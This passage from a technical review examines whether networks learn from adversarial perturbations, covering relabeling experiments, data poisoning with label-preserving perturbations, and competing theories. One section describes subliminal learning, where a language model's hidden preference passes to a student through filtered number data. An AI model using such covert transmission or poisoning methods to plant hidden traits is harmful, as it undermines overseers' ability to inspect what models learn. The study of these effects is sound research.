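Random relabeling did better than deterministic relabeling in all nine comparisons. This fits the two-term formula, in which the effect of the images largely averages out under random labels but not under deterministic ones. The match is only qualitative, because the proofs are limited to two classes and one hidden layer.

The theory offers less support for the successes with deterministic labels, such as 42.8% on CIFAR-10. It explains them only under the added assumption that the first network relies entirely on non-robust features.

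The sparse attack on MNIST could change ten pixels per digit. With random labels, the second network reached 28.4% accuracy, so those pixels contained class information. With deterministic labels it scored 0.71%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it had learned the visible digits with their shifted labels rather than the perturbations. The linear model behaves the same way when the perturbation budget is below the threshold for opposite labels.

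On Fashion-MNIST, the second network learned nothing useful from sparse perturbations added to images, even with random labels, but reached 26.2% accuracy when they were added to noise. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels can't override the features of an object that covers much of the picture. This agrees with the formula, in which the perturbation competes with the image or noise it is added to. The 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence about perturbations of "a few pixels", since the attack could change 150 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

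The noise results are the clearest mismatch with the theorems, which predict that noise should be easier than images because it has no visible features to compete with the perturbation. When noise replaced images, accuracy with L2 perturbations fell from 92.9% to 27.9% on MNIST, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance for every attack. Only sparse perturbations on the two grayscale datasets gave higher accuracy with noise than with images.

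Kumano and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 failure to the difference between noise and natural images, and to the second network's inability to extract features from noise that carry over to photographs. The first network may also contribute. In the orthogonal-data theory, every perturbation points along the same line, but a deep network's gradient can change greatly from one input to another. A perturbation computed at a noise image may therefore have little to do with how the network recognizes a frog in a photograph.

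Kumano and colleagues increased the number of perturbed noise images from 60,000 to 1.2 million on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy generally rose in several cases but barely changed in others, and they suggest that better tuning might remove the difference. The reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they are the best validation results over all epochs (passes through the training data).

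The basic effect on images has held up in later work. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both kinds of relabeling on CIFAR-10 and found that the networks trained on the relabeled images classified clean images well above chance in both cases. They also confirmed that the effect does not occur with perturbations built not to fool other, similarly trained networks. Mouton and colleagues extended the random-relabeling result to biomedical images.

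### Tests of the wide-network theory

In their second paper, Kumano and colleagues tested two-class problems with networks close to those in the theorems. They used the two kinds of Gaussian data described earlier, with shifted class means or with random labels, and two pairs of image classes: the digits 1 and 2, and T-shirts and ankle boots. They varied the dimension, width, budget, number of examples, activation slope and training times, and plotted the results as curves.

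In the main example, the inputs had 100 dimensions and shifted class means. The second network trained only on the perturbations, each 0.01 long, about a thousandth of the length of an input. Kumano and colleagues report that the two networks' predictions agreed more closely in higher dimensions, as the theorem implies, and that the agreement was stable when the networks were wide enough. Without perturbations, accuracy stayed at around 50%.

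About 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the theorem's bound in 100 dimensions is 10,000 units for a total training time of 1. The experiment trained each network for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of at least 0.1, so each had a training time of at least 100. That raises the bound to about 400 million units.

Networks this narrow were almost certainly not in the lazy regime. In a rough calculation for the main example, the input to a typical hidden unit's activation function would change by about 45 over such a run, from a starting value of order 1. The proof requires most of these inputs to keep their signs. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's conclusion, that the two networks agree, more than its explanation of that agreement.

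The margin conditions also look too strict. With the unknown constant C set to 1, the second condition requires |ĝ(z)| to be above 30 in this example, but |ĝ(z)| is only about 1 for a typical input. One reason is again that the proof assumes the worst case for the length of the gradient.

The theory also predicts that learning is harder when the images are present, and the budgets chosen for the Gaussian experiments are consistent with this. Kumano and colleagues used budgets of 0.001√d for perturbations alone, but for perturbed inputs they used 0.01√d with shifted means and 0.1√d with random labels. For the digits and clothing, however, they used a default budget of 0.14 both with and without the images.

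They also tested whether the perturbations point in the predicted direction. They measured this by the average cosine similarity between predicted and measured perturbations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They plotted this average against dimension for the Gaussian data and against the first network's training time for all four data sets.

Training time should matter because the network's random starting weights also contribute to its gradient. In the main example, the learned part of the gradient has a length of about T_f, the training time, and the random part about 0.7. If the lazy approximation held, the similarity would be about 0.14 at a training time of 0.1, 0.82 at 1 and nearly 1 at 10. The images are a harder test than the Gaussian data because their larger inner products give more weight to the gradient term missing from the proof.

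These experiments have three weaknesses. Kumano and colleagues selected the best result from several learning rates, which favors the theory. They measured agreement between the networks on separate test data, but measured the second network's accuracy on the first network's clean training data. The class pairs, digits 1 and 2 or T-shirts and boots, are also easy to separate with a nearly linear boundary. Classes that require a strongly curved boundary would test the agreement condition harder, because averaging the first network's linear approximations can fail for them.

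### Keeping the original labels

The theory makes another prediction, about perturbed images that keep their correct labels. Suppose the attack pushes every training image towards the wrong class, but the second network still trains on the true label. In the linear model with two classes, its weights are

v = w − ε w/‖w‖ = (1 − ε/‖w‖) w

This is the result for opposite relabeling with the sign reversed. The second classifier now learns the right classes from the images and the wrong ones from the perturbations. Once the budget exceeds the threshold ‖w‖, it misclassifies nearly every clean input, even though its training labels would look correct to a person.

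*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of collapse in deep networks. The paper studies data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to make the resulting model fail. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 94.56% accuracy after ordinary training but only 6.25% after training on perturbed images with their original labels. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced accuracy only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45% when the attack pushed each class towards a fixed wrong one.

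The second network classified 99.99% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images according to their labels, but only about 6% of the same images without the perturbations. Its mistakes followed the direction of the attack, so when the attack pushed dog pictures towards "cat", the network called clean cats dogs. Relabeling the perturbed images with the first network's predictions raised accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98%.

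With a fixed map between classes, this experiment and deterministic relabeling use the same training set with the classes renamed. A network that learns from the perturbations will call cats "dog" if dogs pushed towards "cat" keep the label "dog", and will call cats "cat" if those dogs are relabeled "cat". The same renaming can be applied to the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Its second network matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of clean images, so training on the same perturbed images with their true labels should give an accuracy of about 16%. The collapse is therefore expected if networks learn from perturbations, and is only partly independent evidence that they do.

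Fowl and colleagues then removed all the cat pictures from a relabeled training set in which other images carried perturbations towards "cat". The network still learned to recognize clean cats, but it failed on clean frogs because the cat pictures had been the only ones labeled "frog". It tended to classify frogs as trucks, the label on the perturbed frog pictures in its training set. So the network had learned from visible shapes as well as perturbations, consistent with the two terms of the formula.

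The formula matches the details less well. In the linear model, accuracy drops abruptly at the threshold, but Fowl and colleagues found an intermediate accuracy of 40.14% at half the main budget. A single gradient step finds the best perturbation for a linear classifier, but in the deep network a single-step attack reduced accuracy only to 76.35%, while an attack with many steps reduced it to 6.25%. The wide-network theorems assume a single step, so they leave out the large effect that further steps have in deep networks.

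Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, reran the method with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found a smaller but still severe drop in accuracy. With standard random flips and crops of the training images, accuracy was 19.11%, against 91.45% for clean training. Without them, the figures were 35.90% and 83.93%.

Liu and colleagues also computed perturbations from a linear classifier. Their method hides each image's class from that classifier and makes the perturbation predict the label. A deep network trained on the altered images, with the original labels, classified only 12.77% of clean images correctly. Deep networks can therefore learn from the kind of perturbation that the linear model describes, although Liu and colleagues designed theirs to be easy to learn rather than using a standard attack.

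They also find that networks trained partly on such perturbed data become more vulnerable to single-step attacks, which they interpret as a sign of more linear behavior. If so, perturbed training data may push deep networks closer to the regime the theory covers. But the measure is indirect, because a network can become easier to attack without becoming more linear.

The formula and real networks differ more when some of the training images are clean. In the linear model, each example adds its own contribution to the weights, so making a tenth of the data clean has the same effect as reducing the perturbation budget by a tenth, which should barely raise accuracy. But when 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean, Fowl and colleagues measured 85.34% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30% from training on the clean images alone. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with their own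 perturbations, and report that the clean and perturbed images pull the network's weights in nearly perpendicular directions during training. A deep network can apparently learn from both kinds of image without one canceling the other, which the linear model cannot do because its weights are a single weighted sum of the training images.

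## Could the result come from something other than non-robust features?

Deep networks learn from perturbations, but their accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal what they learn. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they learn non-robust features. Three of the comments that *Distill* published in August 2019 question that explanation or limit its scope. Gabriel Goh suggested that perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features. Eric Wallace suggested that the network trained on the perturbations copies the network used to make them. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but from which another learns nothing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to each comment in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

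The explanations predict different accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

| What the second network learns from perturbations | Random relabeling | Deterministic relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Above 10% | Above 10%, if they outweigh visible shapes |
| Traces of robust features | Above 10% | Below 10% |
| A copy of the first network | Near the first network's accuracy | Near the first network's accuracy |
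| Nothing predictive | About 10% | Near zero |
| Measured by Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |

### Traces of robust features

An attack can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly towards the target. When the new labels are chosen at random, even a slight shift gives the feature a positive correlation with them.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. Before the attack, the inputs with the random label "cat" average 0 on this feature. After it, they average 0.1, and the inputs labeled "dog" average −0.1, so a linear classifier would learn the feature with the correct sign. A more flexible classifier might not, because it could fit every training label by assigning 1.1 (perturbed cats) and −0.9 (perturbed dogs) to "cat", and 0.9 (perturbed cats) and −1.1 (perturbed dogs) to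 "dog". That rule gives no clear prediction for clean cats at 1 or clean dogs at −1.

Goh measured the leakage by restricting a classifier to robust features. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as the features. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate exactly how far an attack can move it. He checked that the features stay useful under any perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.25, and that the robust classifier's prediction stays fixed within that distance for at least 80% of test images. Then he trained a new linear classifier on only the ten scores for each relabeled image. It classified 23.5% of clean test images correctly after random relabeling and 6.81% after deterministic relabeling.

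Goh compares the 23.5% with an overall accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the wrong figure. Ilyas and colleagues report 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, but 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the data set Goh used. Guessing gives 10%, so the robust features give 13.5 percentage points above chance, about a quarter of the second network's 53.3.

Goh's figure measures what a classifier can achieve using only these ten features, so it doesn't show that a quarter of the second network's advantage comes from them. A network with access to better features may ignore these ten. The figure could also be too low. Goh calls it a weak lower bound, because nonlinear features from a robust deep network might score higher.

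The deterministic result shows no leakage. If a classifier learned only the shifted labels, matched them on 39% of test images and spread its errors evenly over the other classes, it would score 6.8% on the true labels, almost exactly what Goh measured. The attack could in principle have reversed some of his features, because they were certified only at half its budget of 0.5, but the low score suggests that it mostly didn't. Goh concludes that the random result should be treated with caution and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the deterministic one. Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern and say it was a main reason for including deterministic relabeling.

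Their wider defense contrasts two "worlds". In World 1, a network is vulnerable because it reacts strongly to patterns that don't help classify natural images. In World 2, it is vulnerable because it relies on patterns that do help. They claim that neither relabeling experiment would have given the same result in World 1. That claim is too strong for random relabeling, as a small example shows.

Suppose a visible feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while a second pattern is unrelated to the class and barely varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01. By accident, the first classifier gives the visible feature a weight of 1 and the unrelated pattern a weight of 10. This doesn't hurt accuracy on clean inputs, since the pattern typically changes a score of 1 by only 0.1. But an attack of length 0.2 can change the score by 2 and flip every prediction, moving the unrelated pattern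 by about 0.2 and the visible feature by about 0.02.

With random labels and plenty of data, the averaging rule from the linear model gives the second classifier weights of 0.02 and 0.2. These are in the same ratio as the first classifier's weights, so the second classifier is just as accurate on clean inputs, even though the attack relied on a useless pattern. All the predictive information it learned came from the robust feature. With opposite labels, the robust feature's weight becomes −0.98, and the classifier gets nearly every clean input wrong.

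A learning rule that weights each feature by its reliability would rely almost entirely on the useless pattern, which predicts the random labels very well, and would do no better than guessing on clean inputs. Random relabeling can therefore succeed or fail in World 1, depending on the learning rule. Deterministic relabeling fails with either rule, so the 43.7% is the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

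### Copying the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network with the same architecture and fresh random weights, trained only on these mislabeled images, reached 49.7% on the clean test set.

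The images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network to 99.1% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, then had it label Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures as digits, so a dress might be labeled an "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels scored 91.04% on real digits. Rescaling the clothing pictures using MNIST's mean and variance raised the score to 94.5%.

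Wallace attributes both results to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network and carry information about it. This also applies to perturbation learning, because the first network would assign the target label to nearly every perturbed image. Wallace therefore regards the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a network's errors, and he considers the perturbations unnecessary.

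That is true of Wallace's experiments, where the labels carry information about the first network, but not of theirs. His labels are the first network's mistakes, which usually reflect something in the picture. If the network calls a horse on grass a frog, it may have learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often correct. In the deterministic experiment, the labels follow a rule that doesn't depend on any network, so anything the second network learns about the first must come through the perturbations.

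Engstrom and colleagues reply that the effect transfers between network architectures, so the second network can't be copying weights and must be learning features, as they had originally claimed. They add that a large network has too many degrees of freedom for a data set of this size to determine it completely, and they cite a failed attempt to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its predictions on random noise. Finally, they note that the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images also agree with the first network's predictions, yet a second network can't recover the first from those images.

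The point about architectures rules out a copy of the weights, but the second network could still copy the first one's function, meaning that it gives similar answers for similar inputs. Such a copy can include features that are useless on new data. For example, Wallace scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to fit all 32. A new network trained only on adversarial examples of the first, with their wrong labels, classified 23 of the original points correctly. (Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time.) There was no general pattern to learn, so the second network had recovered part of an arbitrary boundary. In larger experiments with noise by Kumano and colleagues, second networks also recovered up to 99% of a set of random labels.

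"Feature distillation" can therefore mean that the second network learns real regularities or accidental patterns. Engstrom and colleagues make the good point that accidental patterns don't help with new photographs. The second network's accuracy on clean test images shows that at least part of what it copied was predictive. But both robust and non-robust features can be predictive, so the argument supports the feature hypothesis without showing that the features are non-robust.

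The argument about freedom is weaker. Exact recovery of a large network may need more labeled points than any data set contains, but high accuracy needs only approximate recovery. Wallace, for example, recovered a digit network well enough using pictures of clothing.

Nakkiran's images are harder to explain by copying. If labels that agree with the first network were enough, his images should work as well as ordinary adversarial examples, but they don't. Copying also doesn't explain why deterministic relabeling does worse than random relabeling, since the first network agrees with the labels in both. The gap between 63.3% and 43.7% makes sense only if the second network also learns from the visible shapes. Copying and theorems about agreement between two networks both describe the outcome of perturbation learning reasonably well, but neither explains which patterns a new network will pick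 up.

### Subliminal learning as a comparison

In one case involving language models, copying does seem to depend on the weights. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a "teacher" model with an artificial preference for some animal can pass that preference to a "student" through data from which researchers have removed every explicit reference to the animal. The data can be just sequences of numbers.

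Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared starting weights. Under suitable conditions, if a student starts from the same weights as the teacher and trains on its outputs, it moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's changes, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between independently initialized models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the two models to share the internal structures that connect a preference to slight shifts in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model, which come from different developers. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher chose tigers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% before training.

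Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained many small students on number sequences and counted the runs in which a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The table gives the share of such runs and their median increase in the probability of that animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
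|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These shares are well above chance. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 5,010 runs exceeded every control, while by chance more than 586 would do so only 5% of the time. But the effect was far smaller than between identical models. Tang and colleagues also found that much of the signal in Pythia remains when they keep only each number's frequency, so some of it may be simple enough for an unrelated model to detect.

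Perturbation learning works across architectures, whereas subliminal learning needs a closely matched teacher and student. This is probably because each perturbation comes with a class label, so a new network can learn the link between them from the training set. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a preference for tigers from the teacher's numbers. Numbers have no natural connection with tigers, so the student needs something in common with the teacher to link the two.

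The contrast is evidence against a mechanism that depends on matching weights, but it doesn't show that perturbations contain features of natural images. Wallace's digit network also learned from unrelated pictures without sharing the first network's starting weights. However, his labels were for the task he tested it on, whereas the numbers in subliminal learning contain no reference to the animal.

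### Perturbations that teach nothing

Many different perturbations can push the same image to the same target. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for ones that exploit only the peculiarities of a single network. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and this would give a second network something real to learn. To avoid such changes, he trained ten extra networks f_i on the same task from new starting weights, and chose the perturbation to minimize

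L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y)

The first term makes the first network f predict the target t, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class y. The second term therefore penalizes changes that make the picture look more like a plane to networks in general.

Nakkiran compared these perturbations with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, using deterministic relabeling. The table's third column gives the share of attacks that also make a newly trained network predict the target. The last two columns give the accuracy of a second network trained on the perturbed images, measured against the true and the shifted labels.

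| Perturbation | Fools first network | Fools new network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fool the first network almost every time, but they rarely fool the network he tested outside the ensemble. The second network learned to match visible shapes with the shifted labels. Its 2.5% accuracy on the true labels is about what we would expect if its predictions that don't match the shifted labels were spread evenly over the other classes, so there is no sign that it learned anything useful from the perturbations.

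Deterministic relabeling alone can't establish that these perturbations lack class information, because visible shapes might mask a weak signal. The second term of the loss also rewards changes that make the image look more like its true class, and with deterministic labels such changes reinforce the wrong answer. Random relabeling removes both problems. Crawford and colleagues used it in 2026 and measured 11.3% accuracy, close to chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. The corresponding figures with deterministic relabeling were 7.8% and 33.4%. The near-chance result with random labels is the best evidence that these perturbations contain almost no class information.

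The linear model has no weaknesses specific to one classifier. Its averaging rule always produces the same classifier from the same data, so no perturbation could fool one such classifier but not another. Even classifiers trained on different samples differ only by slight noise in their weights. With the earlier numbers (1,000 dimensions and 10,000 inputs), an attack that exploited only this noise would need a length of about 29 to reach the boundary, compared with about 3 for an ordinary attack. A length of 29 is nearly that of a typical input. Deep networks must have private weaknesses that the linear explanation leaves out.

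Nakkiran also gave an example of vulnerability in data with no fragile patterns. The images are CIFAR-sized and either all white or all black, with pixel values of +1 or −1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate white from black even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, and he attributes its later vulnerability to having to bend its decision boundary sharply around the mislabeled examples. The effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

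He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can define a function that matches it on all natural images but differs on images very close to them. This function predicts the class, but a tiny change to the image can reverse its prediction, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Every data set therefore has such features, and we learn nothing about the data from their existence. Goh raised a related problem in another comment, where he added a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one and obtained a single feature that meets the definition.

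Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition permits mixtures of this kind, but argue that their experiment rules them out. With deterministic relabeling, the attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, so the second network would learn the useful part with the wrong label and fail on clean images. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that some fragile patterns are predictive in their own right.

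The two sides largely agree on the main point. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, and they name overfitting to a finite sample and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces as other sources of vulnerability. They maintain only that removing the bugs would not remove the problem. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. His perturbations don't fool other networks, and other networks learn nothing from them. His data set therefore falls on the trend line that links these two properties in their comparison of architectures.

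Another part of Engstrom and colleagues' reply is weaker. Nakkiran had suggested that ordinary attacks leak features of the target class as a side effect. They respond that if the leak were small, the second network would classify mostly by the visible shapes, whereas theirs matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's run with ordinary L∞ perturbations, however, the network matched the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than the true ones (23.7%). Which association dominates evidently depends on the attack and the training, so comparing these rates can't show how much of an ordinary perturbation consists of features.

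### How common are the two kinds?

Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average their outputs. They then compare the averaged outputs for the original and perturbed images using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They divide the result by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the averaged output as much as replacing the image with a real member of the target class would. A value near 0 indicates what they call an adversarial bug, a weakness of one particular network.

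As a check, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them reverted to their original class. Bugs are evidently much more fragile than the patterns that ordinary attacks exploit.

The mix depends strongly on the size of the attack. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that score below 0.10, the loosest of three cutoffs Crawford and colleagues used. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method designed to find weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

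| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Successful weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger attacks nearly always change features that other networks share. This helps reconcile Nakkiran with Ilyas and colleagues, because both kinds of adversarial example exist and standard attacks tend to change features once the budget is large enough. Crawford and colleagues estimate that changing shared features in an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network takes an average L2 perturbation of 0.38, a little below the budget of 0.5 in the original experiment. The average is still 0.38 with sharpness-aware minimization, so that method seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust. Adversarial training raises the average to 1.61.

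The measure rests on the assumption that networks with different random starts use the same features of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for some architectures and data sets, and that the two kinds probably form a continuum. The score also records only whether a perturbation affects other networks, not whether it predicts the class. Networks trained on the same images could share a mistake, for example by fitting the same wrong labels, which the measure would count as a feature. The relabeling experiments are a more direct test, since a shared mistake would not help a second network classify new images.

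Crawford and colleagues also reexamined the "robust" training set of Ilyas and colleagues, which was meant to contain only robust features. In their replication, a network trained on such a set kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network. Bugs don't explain the low accuracy at 8/255, because only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that size scored below 0.10. The network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a training set can't easily contain one without the other. If they are right, the clean division between robust and non-robust features is a simplification, and the partial robustness that Ilyas and colleagues obtained by changing only the data is weaker evidence for that division than it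 first appeared.

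## Do other theories of adversarial perturbations predict the same result?

A theory of what a perturbation contains also implies something about what a second network could learn from it. Three such theories, developed for other purposes, are detailed enough to compare with perturbation learning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace vulnerability to a by-product of gradient descent. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the output of a very wide network into separate features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute vulnerability to networks packing many features into few dimensions. All three theories are compatible with perturbation learning, but none includes a proof that a second network trained on the perturbations generalizes.

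| Theory | What a perturbation contains | Link to perturbation learning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature purification (Allen-Zhu and Li) | A faint sum of all the patterns that determine the label | Conjectured; follows for a simple linear learner |
| Kernel features (Tsilivis and Kempe) | A mixture of robust and non-robust features | Compatible, but no definite prediction |
| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis) | Many features that overlap with the target inside the network | Argued in one sentence |

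### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li assume that each input combines a few patterns from a fixed dictionary, plus noise:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d perpendicular patterns of length 1, and z lists how strongly each pattern is present. Only about k entries of z are nonzero, with k smaller than √d, so each input contains only a few of the patterns. The label is the sign of w* · z. The entries of w* all have roughly the same size, so every pattern is evidence for one class or the other.

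They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on clean data of this kind, becomes almost perfectly accurate. Many of its hidden units end up with weights that are roughly proportional to

M_j + (k/d) Σ w*_i M_i, summed over all i other than j

The first part is a single pure pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture, because it contains a little of every other pattern. This mixture builds up because each training step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label, and the sum of all the patterns, Mw*, always correlates with it.

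A numerical example, which is not in the paper, shows why the mixture is harmless on clean inputs but not under attack. Let d = 10,000, let each input contain 25 patterns with strengths of +0.2 or −0.2, and let every entry of w* be +1 or −1. Without noise, an input has length 1 and its inner product with Mw* is typically about 1, while a perturbation of length 0.2 along Mw* has an inner product of 20 with it. Each hidden unit contains only a little of this direction, but the changes in the active units all push the output the same way.

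According to the theorem, a perturbation along Mw*, pointing away from the true class and slightly shorter than 1/√k, makes the network misclassify nearly every input. This holds even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause. The direction is also the same for every network trained on such data, which explains why the perturbations transfer between them.

If the entries of w* have equal size, Mw* points along the average of yx, the direction the first classifier learns in the linear model. The target labels then cancel as before, and the averaging rule recovers Mw* from randomly relabeled data. It also succeeds with opposite labels, because the attack's length of 0.2 is far above the linear model's threshold of about 0.008 in the example.

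Without noise, Mw* classifies every clean input correctly. In the example, its accuracy falls to about 75% when the noise has the same length as the rest of the input, and to about 60% when the noise is three times as long. The first network does much better because its hidden units filter out weak responses, which removes most of the noise. This is one possible reason a second network beats chance but falls well short of the first.

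The calculation covers a linear learner. A second network with hidden units might also learn the visible patterns backwards, but Allen-Zhu and Li prove nothing about this case. In a footnote, they conjecture that adding dense mixtures to the training data would resemble the approach of Ilyas and colleagues.

In this theory Mw* is a useful, non-robust feature, so perturbations contain class information, which supports the feature hypothesis. But the network's clean accuracy comes from the pure patterns, and the mixture that makes it vulnerable contributes almost nothing to that accuracy. This conflicts with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they rely on fragile features for accuracy.

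The theory also fits the control experiment with a robust first network. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training removes the effect of the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly. They expect the remaining perturbations to contain fewer patterns and look more like real inputs. A second network should still learn something from such perturbations after random relabeling, but after deterministic relabeling the visible content should influence it more than the perturbations do, as in that experiment.

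Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, on this data, a lazily trained version of their network can't do much better than guessing under a small L∞ attack, whatever its weights. But adversarial training can make an ordinary network of the same design robust. The wide-network proof of perturbation learning assumes lazy training, so it covers networks that may be much harder to make robust.

### Features from the neural tangent kernel

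Tsilivis and Kempe start from a measure of how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. This is the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights w:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

In an infinitely wide lazy network, the kernel stays fixed throughout training. If such a network trains to convergence on the squared loss, the kernel and the training data determine its average prediction. Tsilivis and Kempe put the kernel values for all pairs of training images into a matrix, and use its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i to split the prediction into a sum of features:

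f_i(x) = ((v_i · y)/λ_i) Σ_n v_in Θ(x, x_n)

Here y is the list of training labels and v_in is the n-th entry of v_i. A feature counts as useful if its sign predicts the class better than guessing, and as robust if an attack on that feature alone can't push its accuracy to about zero. This definition of robust is looser than the one Ilyas and colleagues used. A two-class feature that is right 20% of the time under attack would count as robust here, although its correlation with the label under attack is negative.

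Tsilivis and Kempe computed the features for MNIST and for the cars and airplanes in CIFAR-10. Many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust, and these looked random to people. The features with the largest eigenvalues, which a network learns first, tended to be robust. One of them seemed to correspond to an image's dominant color, and another to its horizontal edges. The leading features looked similar across seven architectures, which would help explain why perturbations transfer.

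An attacker follows a gradient that is a weighted sum of the gradients of these features, so a perturbation generally contains both robust and non-robust parts. We would expect this from Goh's measurement of robust feature leakage.

They also computed perturbations from the kernel alone, before training any network. On wide two-layer networks, these perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves, eventually to 0%. In this regime, then, effective perturbations can be computed from the training data and the architecture, without the weights of a particular trained network.

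The account doesn't predict how well a second network would do. Relabeling changes the products v_i · y, which changes how much each feature contributes, so the useful features of the first network might not dominate in the second. Tsilivis and Kempe use the relabeling experiment as motivation but do not analyze it.

Their decomposition does reveal something about the wide-network proof by Kumano and colleagues. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the kernel is Φ(x, x′)(x · x′), the same quantity that appears in the proof's formula for the first network. Substituting the features into that formula gives

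f̂(x) = (1/N) Σ_i λ_i f_i(x)

A network trained to convergence on the squared loss adds the features with equal weight, whereas the identity loss in the proof multiplies each feature by its eigenvalue. The identity loss therefore gives more weight to features with large eigenvalues, which Tsilivis and Kempe found to be mostly robust. Non-robust features can still matter in an attack because they change steeply with the input. But the network in the theorem relies on them less than a fully trained one would, so the theorem is weaker evidence about non-robust features.

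### Superposition

A layer with n dimensions can represent more than n features if each input activates only a few of them. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. The features are directions in the layer, and more than n directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also activates others. This interference is usually small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that their effects on a target add up.

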